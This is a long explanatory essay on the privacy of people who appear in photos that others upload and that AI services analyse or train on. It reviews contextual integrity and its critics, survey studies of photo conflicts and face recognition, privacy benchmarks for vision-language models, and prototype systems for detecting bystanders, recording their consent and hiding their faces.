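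People also disagree about the norms that do exist. Anna may think pictures from her party are for the people who came, while one of her friends thinks anything from a party can go online. Prégent reports that James Rule doubts even reasonable observers would agree on which norm should prevail. After September 11, 2001, for example, the USA Patriot Act gave the government a way to get library records. Someone who put security first could call that the library's prevailing norm, and so justify the state's access to searches.

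Courts might make this worse. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the side with more money would usually win an argument over what the context is. Comparisons can also backfire. A search company that accepted a comparison to libraries could claim a right to demand everyone's driving licence, because libraries ask for identification before they lend books. Diamantis does not say that any other theory would protect privacy better.

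Nissenbaum's reply draws on two large surveys with Kirsten Martin, which asked people to judge short descriptions of data practices in which the details varied. Respondents paid attention to all five parameters, and descriptions that left some out were ambiguous. Some apparent disagreement therefore comes from vague questions. If a survey asks whether a company may "use" photos of someone, one person may imagine printing them and another may imagine face recognition. But people can still disagree about the same complete description. Hoyle, Stark and colleagues conclude in *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online* that both individual preferences and social context influence photo sharing, so better questions would probably reduce the disagreement without ending it.

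Companies can also change the norms through repeated small intrusions. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes "nicks", small losses of privacy that people get used to one at a time, such as those from cameras in doorbells and glasses. Because what the law counts as a violation depends on people's expectations, each adjustment lowers the standard for the next. Suppose people object only when a practice exceeds what they are used to by more than 10 points on some scale of intrusiveness, and get used to anything that lasts a few years. A company that moves 9 points at a time will have moved 45 points after five rounds without protest, though a single jump of 45 would have caused an outcry. Photo apps that began by sorting faces and now answer questions about them have taken steps of this kind.

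Diamantis adds that the process runs mostly one way. A company that loses in court can alter its practice slightly and try again, whereas a practice that survives gradually becomes what everyone expects. He quotes Nissenbaum's hope that the robustness of social contexts will stop this shift in expectations. The second test gives her a better answer than that hope, because an evaluator can use it to condemn a practice that everyone has got used to. Comparing a new use of a photo with the norms that applied when people shared it is also a partial remedy. A company could not justify training on a photo from 2019 by showing that people expect it now. This does not help with photos taken after expectations have shifted.

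A theory that starts from existing norms may protect bad ones. Ibo van de Poel, whose criticism Prégent summarizes, worries about technologies that reinforce old injustices while following established norms. Party photos raise a mild version of this problem, because custom largely lets whoever holds the camera decide. That is hard on a caterer, who is at work and can't easily tell a client's guests to stop.

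Nissenbaum replies that she only presumes in favour of existing norms, because they are usually a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may call this naïve, since powerful people shape the compromise. The presumption gives way when a new flow of information is plainly good. For example, a blind guest who asks an assistant to describe the party photo departs from the old norm by sending it to a company and getting back a description of Anna, but the description lets the guest enjoy the picture along with everyone else. The reply works less well for the caterer. An evaluator could use the second test to find the custom unfair to her, but as Prégent points out, a practice that matches the norms may never reach that test, because it passes the first.

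These objections make little difference to the clearest cases. Almost any plausible account of the norms would allow the guest to send the photo to her friends and forbid a service from tracking the caterer across other people's albums. The objections matter much more for the assistant and the training run, because the verdict on those uses depends on which norm an evaluator starts from and how much weight each interest gets.

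### Testing image-reading models against the norms

An assistant that reads photos must distinguish appropriate answers from inappropriate ones. Researchers have used contextual integrity to test whether models can do so, at first with text. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark that Hussain and colleagues summarize, found that leading models behaved differently when carrying out tasks than when answering questions directly, and leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions. CIMemories (2025) gave models stored profiles of invented users and found that they often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately. A photo library is a similar kind of memory, but much of it is about people other than the user.

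*MPCI-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to images. According to its survey of earlier benchmarks, CI-Bench applied contextual integrity to 44,000 cases, all text, while SPY-Bench had 32,700 cases with images but did not build on the theory. MPCI-Bench presents its cases in matched positive and negative versions, which should stop a model from scoring well just by refusing everything. In some cases the model needs the image to complete the task, so protecting privacy can interfere with the task.

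Other work on images has focused on location. The VLM-GeoPrivacy benchmark tests whether models follow contextual norms about revealing where someone took a photo, and *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) covers the same subject. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World* (2026) criticizes existing image tests for using single still pictures, which can't expose failures that arise when a model acts in a physical space. Single pictures are also a poor test for photo libraries, where the most revealing inferences come from combining pictures.

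Whoever writes such a benchmark also has to decide the right answers in advance, which means settling the disputes about norms that Rule and Diamantis describe. It is fairly easy to decide whether an assistant should tell a stranger Anna's address, but much harder to decide whether an assistant helping the guest choose wine for Anna should mention that she seems to have stopped drinking.

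## What do people object to when others upload photos of them?

To judge a use of the party photo by the norms of friendship, we need some idea of what friends object to. Researchers have been asking people about this for years, but nearly always about photos that other people will look at. They have learned a good deal about friends who posed, less about people like the caterer, and not much about AI services.

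### How often people object, and who gives way

In *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such, Porter and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,033 people in the United States who shared photos online. They asked 496 about the last photo they had posted that made somebody unhappy, and the other 537, whom they called co-owners, about the last time they were unhappy with a photo of themselves that somebody else had posted.

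Almost everyone (99.3 percent) described a conflict, but the survey had asked for one, so the figure doesn't show how common conflicts are. A question about the previous two months is more useful, and 53 percent of the co-owners said they had been unhappy at least once in that time about a photo of them. Only 3 percent had been unhappy five times or more, while 42 percent had been happy that often. Respondents rated about 70 percent of the conflicts 1 or 2 on a five-point severity scale, and about 10 percent 4 or 5. So most people seem to like most of the photos their friends post of them and are occasionally annoyed by one.

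In one survey of disputed photos, drinking was the most common topic and parties were the most common occasion. People complained about how they came across, about the wrong people seeing the picture, and about having no control over who saw it. Family and friends made up more than 80 percent of the relationships between the people pictured, and acquaintances and co-workers only about 6 percent. Such and colleagues suggest that people are more careful around those they trust less, and 53 percent of the people pictured said they change how they behave offline to keep out of photos. But people can object only to photos they come across. A caterer photographed by a guest has no link to the guest's account and would probably never see the picture, so the scarcity of people like her in the survey doesn't show that they wouldn't mind.

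Ninety percent of the uploaders had not asked anyone before posting the photo, though a third of all uploaders wished they had, and 96 percent of the co-owners said nobody had asked them. This does not prove that asking prevents conflicts, because the survey covered only photos that caused one. If uploaders ask just as rarely about photos that everyone likes, asking may make no difference. About 26 percent of uploaders said they generally ask permission before posting, but only 10 percent had asked about the photo that caused the conflict. This difference hints that asking helps, although people may also exaggerate their good habits.

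In three quarters of the conflicts, either the photo was taken down or nobody did anything. Taking the photo down resolved all 338 conflicts where it happened. When nobody did anything, 299 of 441 conflicts remained unresolved. Only 31 respondents described an uploader who replaced the photo, cropped it or blurred a face, but these compromises always resolved the conflict.

Whether the uploader took a photo down depended mostly on whether the person in it complained. Among the 257 people who complained, the uploader took the photo down for 129 and did nothing for 81. The other 280 unhappy people didn't complain, and none of them reported that the photo came down. A third of those who didn't complain did not want to upset the uploader or the others in the picture, and a quarter thought it wasn't worth complaining. The photo came down for 129 of the 537 unhappy people, or 24 percent.

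Uploaders considered 86 percent of the conflicts resolved, while co-owners considered 54 percent resolved. Part of the gap exists because uploaders could describe only the conflicts they knew about, and they nearly always knew because someone had complained. But even the co-owners who did complain considered only 74 percent resolved.

Some people who said nothing to the uploader removed their own name tags instead. Untagging removes the link to a person's profile but leaves the picture up, and Such and colleagues found that few respondents understood its limits. Earlier, in *Moving beyond untagging*, Besmer and Lipford (2010) ran a focus group on tagged photos, then designed a tool that let a tagged person suggest to the uploader who should see the picture. Such and colleagues reported that uploaders were generally very accommodating. Together the two studies suggest that many uploaders would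 respect a friend's wishes if they heard them, and that the main obstacle is the awkwardness of speaking up.

Companies hear even less. Only 5 percent of the co-owners' complaints went to the website or app, and only about 47 percent of the co-owners complained at all. Since

0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02,

about two in a hundred unhappy people took the matter to the company. All of these people knew about the photo, too. A company that judged from its complaints whether bystanders mind would miss nearly everyone who does.

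### What makes a photo feel private

Surveys of past conflicts can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the friendship. Hoyle and colleagues avoided this problem by showing strangers' photos to 279 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw up to ten pictures taken inside homes and imagined seeing each one on social media, having taken it, and being in it (or living there, if the room was empty). The table gives the percentage of pictures they judged private and unsuitable for posting.

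| Who is in the picture | Saw it online | Took it | Were in it, or it showed their home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.1 | 12.9 | 20.8 |
| One man | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.9 |
| One woman | 34.9 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Two women | 13.9 | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| A man and a woman | 9.3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

Photos of a person alone are the most sensitive, and people who imagine being that person are about 7 points more protective than people who imagine taking the photo. This small gap disappears for the picture of a man and a woman. Whether the room was a bedroom made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

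Among respondents who imagined taking the photo or being in it, the odds of judging it private were a little over 40 percent lower when the people in it were looking at the camera. This result is only suggestive because the analysis was not part of the original design. Applied to the party, it would give the host, who was bent over her cake, a better complaint than the friends who smiled at the camera.

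Pictures in the study looked less private the more people they showed, but this doesn't mean that group photos are harmless. No picture included more than two people, and everyone pictured was an adult who appeared to be white. A photo of nine people may look like a public occasion to a viewer and still be the only record of where one of them, such as the caterer, was that night.

Background details also matter. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people how comfortable they would be sharing computer-generated photos. Each photo had a face, document or screen in the foreground, either alone or with one or two other sensitive things behind it, such as a tattoo, medicine package, landmark or another face. Half were set in a café and half in an office. They published the same study at a security symposium in February 2026, so the two papers count as one piece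 of evidence.

When the background details in a photo were unrelated, people's feelings depended mostly on the most sensitive one. If a medicine package on the table made someone uneasy about sharing a photo of Anna, a famous building visible through the window would add little to that unease. But related details could together cause more concern than either did alone.

The study's design limits both results. To keep the survey short, the researchers had participants rank the background objects, then showed them only pairs that included the one that bothered them least. The study therefore never tested two very sensitive objects together, and their effects might well add up. The setting also affected people's judgments, but the café pictures showed a woman and the office pictures showed a man. Hoyle and colleagues found a large difference between pictures of a lone woman and a lone man, so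 some of the apparent effect of the setting could come from the person in the picture.

### Purpose counts for more than place

Neither photo experiment covered what would happen to the picture after someone posted it. The best evidence on that comes from research on cameras in public places. In *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) followed 123 people in Pittsburgh for ten days each. When a participant visited somewhere such as a shop, a gym or a library, an app described a plausible use of cameras there and asked whether the participant would allow it. The researchers collected answers to 2,328 scenarios, varying the purpose, the place, how long the operator would keep the footage, and whether it would share the data.

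Purpose affected the answers most. Close to 70 percent of respondents would allow ordinary security cameras with no analysis of faces, but barely 20 percent would allow an employer to use face recognition to predict workers' productivity. Even using a face in place of an ID card multiplied the odds of refusal by 5.5 compared with ordinary cameras. Someone with a 30 percent chance of refusing ordinary cameras would have about a 70 percent chance of refusing this use.

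Place mattered too, but less. The odds of refusal were 5.5 times higher in libraries and three times higher in restaurants and cafés than in large public places such as stadiums. People were less comfortable when the operator would share data with others. How long the operator would keep the footage did not significantly affect whether people would allow a use, although privacy rules often cover it in detail.

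Advertising was no more acceptable when the system guessed a shopper's age or ethnicity without identifying the person. Three of the ten interviewees saw this anonymous version as a form of profiling. A company that blurs names but still has an assistant describe the people in a photo may face the same objection.

In *Facial Recognition*, Zhang, Feng and Sadeh (2021) analysed the participants' explanations for their answers. People worried about errors and bias, what the software could infer, and a dragnet effect from cameras being everywhere. The explanations come from the same 123 people, so they add detail but no new sample.

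Neither Hoyle's team nor Zhang's compared scenarios in which the operator had asked for consent with scenarios in which it had not. Zhang's participants said what they would choose if they had a choice. How much asking affects acceptance is therefore unknown, even though most proposals for bystanders rely on consent.

### Parents who post their children

Some bystanders are the uploader's own children. O'Leary and Marechal (2026), in *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research*, surveyed 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France for the two countries' data protection regulators. In the previous year, 75 percent of the Irish parents and 71 percent of the French parents had shared something about their children online, mostly photos. WhatsApp was the most popular channel in both countries, and most parents said they shared only with people they know.

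According to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*, about 40 percent of parents rarely or never asked for the child's consent before posting, and one in ten regretted something they had shared. Parents who posted most often, including those who consider themselves influencers, were less consistent about consent and shared more sensitive details. Among parents who shared nothing, only 4 percent in Ireland and 3 percent in France gave the child's disagreement as a reason. Parents seem to mostly decide on their own, though many of the children are too young to have an opinion.

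The researchers questioned the parents, so the survey can't measure how many children mind. A parent is both the uploader and the person who would normally consent for the child, and a parent who sees no problem won't report one. The party guest is in a different position because the child in her photo isn't hers. In Such's survey, 23 percent of the complaints uploaders described came from someone who was not in the photo, such as a parent objecting to a picture of their child.

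### What the studies leave open about AI

Set side by side, the studies cover fairly few of the things that an AI service does with a photo.

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such and colleagues | 1,033 people who share photos | Their own most recent conflict | Posting for other people to see |
| Hoyle and colleagues | 279 online workers | Strangers' photos taken in homes | Posting on social media |
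| Zhang and colleagues | 123 people in Pittsburgh | Camera scenarios at places they visited | Face recognition and other analysis of live video |
| Akcay and colleagues | 92 people | Computer-generated photos | Sharing photos |
| O’Leary and Marechal | 2,047 parents | Their own habits and worries | Posting and messaging, with some attention to AI |

The first four studies did not examine how people would feel if somebody else's upload of them helped to personalize an assistant or train a model. The Irish and French survey comes closest. In Ireland, 55 percent of parents cited risks from AI, according to Irish Legal News, and 66 percent worried about strangers misusing their children's images. But the survey's summary mentions deepfakes (convincing fake pictures), and parents who fear those may or may not object to a model training on real photos of their children.

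*A survey of US public perspectives on facial recognition technology* found that 22 percent of respondents said they would prefer to opt out of both the DNA and the face-imaging parts of a health study. They were considering pictures of themselves in a study they had joined. The caterer has not joined any study, and companies usually have a less popular purpose than health research.

How much people mind a photo being shared may not predict how much they mind AI services using it. Conflicts between friends are mostly about embarrassing photos, and the embarrassment depends on who sees them. A picture of Anna with a drink in her hand could upset her if her colleagues saw it, but its use in training might not bother her, since they wouldn't see it. The picture of the caterer in a doorway is too dull to start a quarrel on Facebook, but it may be the one that lets a service connect her three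 evenings. People could easily object more to sharing Anna's photo but more to AI use of the caterer's.

The ways people resolve these conflicts don't work with AI services either. Deleting the photo ended every conflict in which an uploader tried it, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the photo. Friends also settle disputes with apologies, jokes and promises to ask next time, which only work between people who will see each other again.

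The participants in Zhang's study visited places where they already expected cameras, yet their answers changed a great deal with the purpose of the analysis. People's acceptance of a picture is therefore poor evidence that they accept what someone does with it later. It is unknown how many people who like being in a friend's album would object to a company training AI on it. A fairly inexpensive survey could find out by describing the same party photo and varying only its use and whether anyone had asked the people in it.

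### Concern and behaviour

People often say they worry about privacy but act as though they don't, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. Most Irish parents fear that strangers will misuse pictures of their children, yet most post such pictures. Ní Aodha's *Quarter of adults pay little or no attention* reports another Irish survey, in which a quarter of 1,034 adults paid little or no attention to how organisations use their data, though there was significant concern about children's data. Someone building a photo service might conclude that most of the worry isn't serious.

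Most photo conflicts are mild, and a quarter of the co-owners who kept quiet thought the matter wasn't worth a complaint. In Hoyle's study, 83 percent of respondents described themselves as private people, but they judged only about 26 percent of the pictures private when they imagined being in them. How much people say they care about privacy is a weak guide to what they will object to.

But Hoyle and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between what people say about photo privacy and what they do may arise partly because surveys don't specify the social context, so people answer about one situation and act in another. Parents who fear strangers seeing photos of their children, for example, are behaving sensibly when they send those photos to grandparents on WhatsApp.

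The argument from behaviour is also weaker for bystanders, because the behaviour usually isn't theirs. Posting without asking shows how much an uploader cares about her friends' privacy, not how much the friends care. The same is true of the users who valued a friend's information at under three cents. The friends' own silence is better evidence, but a third of the co-owners in Such's survey who stayed quiet did so to avoid upsetting people. A company could count silence as acceptance only if it knew that the bystanders had heard about the use of their photos and could object without embarrassing anyone.

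People may lose interest in notices about face recognition while still objecting to it. When Zhang's study began, 51 percent of participants wanted a notice every time they came within range of face recognition. By the end, 44 percent of that group had settled for fewer notices. Yet over the study's ten days, participants became more likely to refuse the uses that the app described. The daily questions may have made them warier, but one participant who had grown used to the idea wrote of having "become desensitized to the practice." Across all the scenarios, wanting a notice and wanting to refuse had almost no correlation (0.05), so a company would be wrong to treat ignored notices as agreement.

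## Can software find the bystanders and carry out their wishes?

Many uploaders would respect a friend's wishes if they knew them, but friends often keep quiet, and the caterer will probably never see the photo. For more than a decade, researchers have been building software to address this problem. Some programs detect people in the background so that the uploader or the service can hide them. Others let people say in advance whether they want to appear in other people's photos, then apply that choice to each new photo.

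### Finding the people in the background

Before writing a program, Hasan and colleagues studied how people tell a photo's subject from a bystander by looking at the picture. They used photos of one to five people from a public collection, drew a box around one person at a time, and had at least three of 387 online workers judge each person. The most common reasons for calling someone a bystander were that the photo wasn't focused on them and that they just happened to be there. The workers were unanimous about only a third of the people, which limits how well any program can do.

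The workers also rated each person on questions such as whether they were posing. The strongest predictor of being a subject was whether a similar-looking stranger could replace the person without changing the photo's purpose. People who could easily be replaced were much less likely to be subjects, while people who posed or took up more of the frame were more likely to be.

A program can't measure directly whether somebody is replaceable. The team therefore trained one to estimate how the workers would have rated the person, using body position, facial expression and other image features. It then classified the person as a subject or a bystander from those estimates and the person's size in the picture. It was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a program that used only size, position and the number of people, and 60 percent for calling everyone a subject. Its accuracy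 was 93 percent where all the workers agreed and 80 percent where only two-thirds did. On photos from a different collection, it was 84 percent overall.

Hasan's method works only when the whole body is visible. Niu and colleagues found that 87 percent of the Twitter pictures they had examined for exposed faces cut off part of someone's body, so they built a classifier that works mainly from faces. It compares each face's size, sharpness and contrast with the rest of the picture, and also uses the face's position, the angle of the head and the number of faces. They trained it on nearly 44,000 labelled faces. It correctly classified 95.8 percent of the faces in Twitter pictures, against 82.7 percent for Hasan's method, and the gap was wider on ordinary photos (93.2 against 75.3 percent). But they had to rebuild Hasan's program from its published description, and they scored both against their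 own definition of a bystander, so the real gap may be smaller.

Accuracy per face overstates how often a whole photo comes out right. On pictures with six to ten subjects, like the one from the party, the newer program was right about 93 percent of faces. If its errors were independent, the chance of sorting all eight people correctly would be

0.93^8 ≈ 0.56.

Even a perfect program would establish only who took part in the photo. Niu and colleagues examined 200 pictures and found that bystanders included people who hadn't noticed the camera, people who were visibly reluctant, relatives of the photographer, and staff in shops and restaurants who knew they might be photographed but had little say in it. Existing software can identify only those who hadn't noticed. The caterer belongs with the staff, and she could be looking straight at the lens. The five friends would count as subjects, so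 a program that hides bystanders would leave them visible.

### What uploaders do on their own

In *I-Pic*, Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016) surveyed 227 people whom they had recruited through their own mailing lists and social networks. Ninety-six percent said they cared about bystanders' privacy when they took photos, but about half of the respondents attached a condition, such as that protecting bystanders should take little effort or the picture should still look good.

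Behaviour on Twitter was very different. Niu and colleagues ran their classifier on 27,800 pictures of ordinary people that 3,036 users had posted. More than 99 percent of the bystanders' faces were fully visible. Of the 2,068 users who posted a picture with a bystander in it, 38 had hidden even one such face. Users hid friends a little more often, with 189 of 2,973 doing so at least once. These counts miss anyone who protected a bystander by cropping a photo or not posting it. Still, they suggest that few uploaders would blur a bystander's face unprompted.

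Users who did try to protect people in their photos were inconsistent. Of 363 pictures they had altered to protect someone, 124 still showed other people's faces, and in 106 of those the user had hidden friends but not bystanders.

### Systems that apply people's answers

ConsenShare, which Olteanu and colleagues designed in 2018, asks people about each photo. One company hosts the photos, and another, the identity service, holds registered users' face templates and contact details. Suppose Anna has registered with webcam pictures of herself, and the guest wants to share the party photo.

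1. The guest's device cuts out the eight faces. She can blur any that she doesn't want to ask about.
2. The identity service checks that no faces are left in the background and signs it. The photo host publishes the background with gaps where the faces were.
3. For each face, the guest's device computes a template, encrypts it so that only the identity service can read it, and sends it by way of the photo host.
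4. The identity service looks for the closest registered template and, if it is close enough to Anna's, notifies her.
5. Anna receives the background and her own face, but nobody else's, along with the uploader's name and the intended audience.
6. If she agrees, her device releases a key. The photo host decrypts her face, checks it against the template from step 3 and puts it back. If she refuses or doesn't reply, the gap stays.

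The team tried this on 17,257 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The uploader had to send about twice as much data as the photo contains, because the background is sent twice, and finding the faces took an ordinary computer about 20 seconds. The test left out the search in step 4, so it measured how much data and computing time the system needs but not whether requests would reach the right people. In a survey of 321 Facebook users, 54 percent said they would use such a system, but only 39 percent were comfortable with registering photos of their face.

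I-Pic applies people's preferences when someone takes a picture. Anna sets hers for different places and times, such as yes at home and no at the gym, and her phone broadcasts the current one, encrypted, over Bluetooth. When the guest takes a photo, the guest's phone finds the faces and compares them with the face templates of people nearby. Each person's template stays with a cloud service they have chosen. The comparison uses a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their data. The guest's phone can read Anna's preference only if Anna is in the picture. It then shows or hides each matched face according to that person's preference, and blurs any face that matches nobody.

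Aditya and colleagues registered 15 volunteers and took 387 photos. In a sample of 687 faces, they reported that the system violated the person's preference 14 percent of the time. That figure understates how often the system failed to hide people, because it includes faces that didn't need hiding. Most of the people had not registered, so the researchers made up their preferences, assuming that everyone who posed was willing and giving each of the other 502 a yes or a no at random. About 250 faces should therefore have been hidden, and the system left 97 of them visible, or nearly 40 percent. Most of these failures happened because the software didn't find the face, and it did worst at a crowded indoor party lit by lamps. Face detection has improved a great deal since 2016, so a new version would probably do better.

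Cardea (Shu, Zheng and Hui, 2016) stores users' preferences and face templates on one trusted server. Users can ask to be hidden in certain places, in certain kinds of scene, or when a particular person is also in the picture. They can override these settings with a hand gesture, using a victory sign for yes or a raised palm for no. In 224 test photos, Cardea hid 80 percent of the faces it should have hidden and left alone 91 percent of the others. It missed 23 percent of the raised palms but only 2 percent of the victory signs, so it was much better at detecting agreement than refusal. The researchers discarded photos in which the software hadn't found the face, so these results can't be compared directly with I-Pic's.

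According to Olteanu and colleagues, Face/Off, a 2015 design for social networks, lets each person in a photo restrict who can see their own face, and it works with the networks' existing privacy settings. The restrictions apply when someone views the photo. But users have to trust the network, which holds the whole photo. Face/Off could stop Anna's colleagues from seeing her with a drink, but it couldn't stop the company from training on the photo.

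ConsenShare and I-Pic hide faces before the photo reaches the company that will host it, so they protect people from the company as well as from viewers. But once Anna says yes, the company has her face, and neither system lets her agree to the album but refuse the training.

### Recognizing someone who refuses to be recognized

Suppose the caterer objects to face recognition and wants a photo service to leave her out. To find her in other people's photos, the service has to keep a template of her face and compare it with the faces people upload, so by opting out she would be agreeing to more face recognition than if she had said nothing.

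How serious this problem is depends on what the software does with a face it doesn't recognize. Cardea leaves the face visible, so people who want to be hidden have to register. I-Pic and ConsenShare hide it, so the caterer doesn't have to register, and only people who want to be visible need to provide a face template. I-Pic still has to measure her face to find out that it matches nobody, but a system could delete the measurement at once, as Facebook did with its face signatures. Hiding unknown faces removes most of the problem, but it considerably degrades the photos.

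I-Pic uses encryption so that the photographer's phone never gets Anna's template and the cloud services don't find out whether she was in the picture. But Anna has to trust the service that holds her template. The design also assumes that her service and the photographer's don't cooperate, because together they could work out the templates of the people in the photo. ConsenShare makes a similar assumption about its two companies.

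Matching faces on the photographer's phone avoids a central store, but the phone needs something to compare them with. Hasan and colleagues describe a system in which people's phones broadcast their facial features to nearby cameras. Aditya and colleagues point out that Bluetooth passes through walls, so a neighbour could collect the features of people he had never seen. A phone could avoid this problem for people whose photos it already groups by face. If Anna asked the guest to leave her out, the guest could mark her group once, and the phone could hide her in every picture it sent out. This would need no new template, but it wouldn't help the caterer, whom the guest doesn't know.

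Visible tags avoid templates. One proposal put a barcode on clothing, and another used logos that each stood for an instruction such as "blur my face". Tags work for people who have no account anywhere. Shu and colleagues doubt that many people would wear them, although a badge on a caterer's apron might be practical if her employer agreed. A tag also shows the wearer's preference to everyone, including people who might take advantage of it, and it can't change with the situation. Only 13 percent of people in Aditya's survey gave the same answer for every kind of place, so a fixed tag would sometimes be wrong for nearly everyone else.

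Registers of faces cause problems of their own. If Anna doesn't want to be photographed with a former boyfriend, Cardea needs about ten templates of his face to detect when to hide her, and it doesn't require his consent. Registers can also produce false matches. At the earlier rate of one in 100,000, if ten million people had registered with ConsenShare, the caterer's face would match about 100 strangers. The identity service would send the request to the closest match, who would see her face and could agree on her behalf. I-Pic largely avoids this by comparing faces only with those of people nearby.

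### Whose answer counts

Once a system has everyone's answers, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose again that each of the eight people in the party photo agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, 0.8 people per photo would refuse.

| Rule | How often the guest can share the photo | What happens to people who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The guest decides | Always | They appear anyway |
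| A majority decides | 99.5 percent of the time | They nearly always appear anyway |
| Everyone must agree | 43 percent of the time | Nobody appears, including people who agreed |
| Each person decides about their own face | Always, though 57 percent of photos lose at least one face | Only they are hidden |

Majority voting gives nearly the same result as letting the guest decide, because if eight people are each 90 percent likely to agree, a majority will almost never refuse. The per-face rule looks best on average, but the average counts every face equally. The guest loses almost nothing if the software hides the caterer, but a birthday photo without Anna may not be worth sharing.

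Votes also ignore how strongly people feel. Olteanu and colleagues mention a design based on the Clarke tax, a method from game theory in which each person states how much an outcome is worth to them, the total decides, and anyone whose answer changed the result pays what it cost the others. Take the earlier figures, in which the guest gains 3, each friend gains 0.5, and Anna and her daughter lose 0.5 each, but suppose the caterer loses 5. The total is

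3 + 2.5 − 1 − 5 = −0.5,

so the photo stays private. Without the caterer the total would have been 4.5, so she pays 4.5. The method is meant to stop people from exaggerating, but here it charges a woman who was at work for keeping her picture off the internet.

These rules assume that everybody can answer, but four of the eight people have no account. If everyone must agree, the photo can't go out until somebody reaches all four some other way. If each person decides for themselves and the software hides anyone who hasn't answered, about 3.6 of the eight faces would be visible on average. If the software shows them instead, about 7.6 would be visible, including the faces of four people nobody had asked.

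### Does hiding a face hide the person?

Among the Twitter pictures, Niu and colleagues found 624 faces that users had altered for privacy. Ordinary software could still detect 70 of them, including 17 of the 84 that were only blurred and 52 of the 490 that were covered with things like stickers or blocks of colour. Covers often failed because they hid only part of the face, such as the eyes, while blurred bystanders were often not blurred enough. Detecting a face is easier than working out whose it is, so these figures don't show how many people software could have identified.

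Clothes and surroundings can also identify people. Niu's team chose nine people whose faces users had partly hidden in some pictures but not in others, and identified them from the scene and their clothes. If the guest blurs Anna's face in one party photo and shares another that shows it, software that matches clothing, as Apple's does, could link the two photos.

Replacing the whole face or body with something else hides more. Some Twitter users had pasted another real person's face over the original, which may only pass the problem on to that person. Image generators can now invent a replacement, and *Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) reports that earlier studies found this effective. The seven experienced image editors in the paper's own study liked how natural the results could look, but one complained that the generator produced "weird people". Several preferred ordinary editing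 for some jobs because it always does the same thing.

Which filter people prefer depends on the picture. Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, asked 20 blind and visually impaired people about blurring, pixelation, solid masks and filling the area in to match its surroundings. The pictures included children and strangers in the background, embarrassing moments and medical scenes. Participants liked pixelation least, and no other method was best for everything. They felt more comfortable sharing filtered pictures than unfiltered ones with family, friends and strangers. Because they couldn't check the results by eye, their ratings reflect trust in a method rather than how well it worked. An earlier study that Das and colleagues cite found that sighted people preferred masks for personal content and blurring for bystanders.

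A person in the photo might choose differently from the person sharing it. A guest sharing a party photo would probably prefer blurring because it preserves the look of the party, while a caterer in the photo has more reason to want a solid block or a generated replacement.

### Assistants that warn the uploader

Some newer tools, such as Imago Obscura, try to make uploaders notice the problem. The user describes in ordinary words why they are sharing a picture and what worries them. One AI model labels the objects in the photo, and another uses the labels and the description to list risks, including some the user didn't mention. The tool then recommends a way to hide each risk, explains how that would change the picture, and makes the change if the user agrees. Monteiro and colleagues had 15 people try it on their own photos. The participants said that it pointed out risks they would have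 missed and that the ones they cared about were easy to fix. A lab study this small can't show whether people would keep using the tool at home.

With a tool like this, the guest could have learned that a caterer was in the doorway, but not what the caterer wanted. The tool is designed around the user's own concerns, so a guest who isn't worried about the caterer may well skip the warning. In the team's earlier study, editors who chose the same photo often hid different things because they imagined sharing it for different reasons.

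Imago Obscura is also designed to protect against human viewers looking for private details. Its threat model explicitly excludes automated analysis with no person involved, which is what happens when an AI service processes the photo. A blur that satisfies a bystander might therefore not stop software from grouping the face with other photos of the same person. If the models that detect risks run on a company's servers, the photo has already left the phone by the time the warning appears.

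### Why people don't use these systems

I-Pic, Cardea and ConsenShare were research prototypes, and nothing like them has become a standard part of phones or photo services. I-Pic's tablet often took 25 seconds to find the faces in a photo, but phones now do this routinely, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

A more stubborn obstacle is that these systems need many users before they are useful to anyone. If one person in ten used I-Pic, the chance that both the guest and the caterer used it would be one in a hundred. Hiding unknown faces makes the problem worse while few people are registered. Even if every registered person agreed to appear, the guest's phone would show an average of 0.8 of the eight faces at the party, and she would soon go back to her ordinary camera. Leaving unknown faces visible would suit her better, but the system would then do nothing for the nine bystanders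 in ten who hadn't registered.

The uploader also has to wait for answers and may end up with a photo full of gaps, and the company has to pay for the extra traffic and the identity service. Most of the benefit, however, goes to people who may not be the company's customers. Olteanu and colleagues expected that new laws, the risk of lawsuits and a better reputation would persuade companies to adopt such a system anyway. They also suggested that Facebook could act as the identity service, because it already had its users' faces. Facebook has since decided to delete its face templates, so a company that wanted this role would have to collect new ones.

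No system can force an unwilling uploader to take part. Because anyone can pick up another camera, Aditya and colleagues aimed only to make it easy for willing photographers to respect bystanders' wishes. Systems that work when someone takes a picture also don't help bystanders in the trillions of photos that people have already stored.

Niu and colleagues propose a simpler approach, in which the platform runs a bystander detector on each upload, shows the uploader the people it finds and offers to blur them. Nobody would need to register, and the platform wouldn't need any templates. But there is no good time to ask when a phone backs up its camera roll overnight, and few people want strangers blurred in their own albums.

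Training is easier to handle, because the company could blur every face in the copies it uses for training and leave the album unchanged. It wouldn't need to know who anyone was or what they wanted. The model would learn less about faces, and clothes and surroundings would still be visible, but the guest would lose nothing.

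## What choices have companies given people in other users' photos?

No large company asks everyone in a photo for consent, as I-Pic and ConsenShare were designed to do. Companies have offered simpler choices, which differ in who decides and what happens if that person does nothing. Some services require uploaders to promise that they have any permission they need, but don't verify this. Others turn a feature on and let account holders turn it off, or leave it off until the person pictured turns it on. A company can also withhold a feature from a whole region, usually because of the law there.

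The caterer is the hardest case for all of these designs because she has no account and doesn't know about the photo. A fair test of each design is whether she could find out what the service does with her face, refuse, and have the company act on her refusal.

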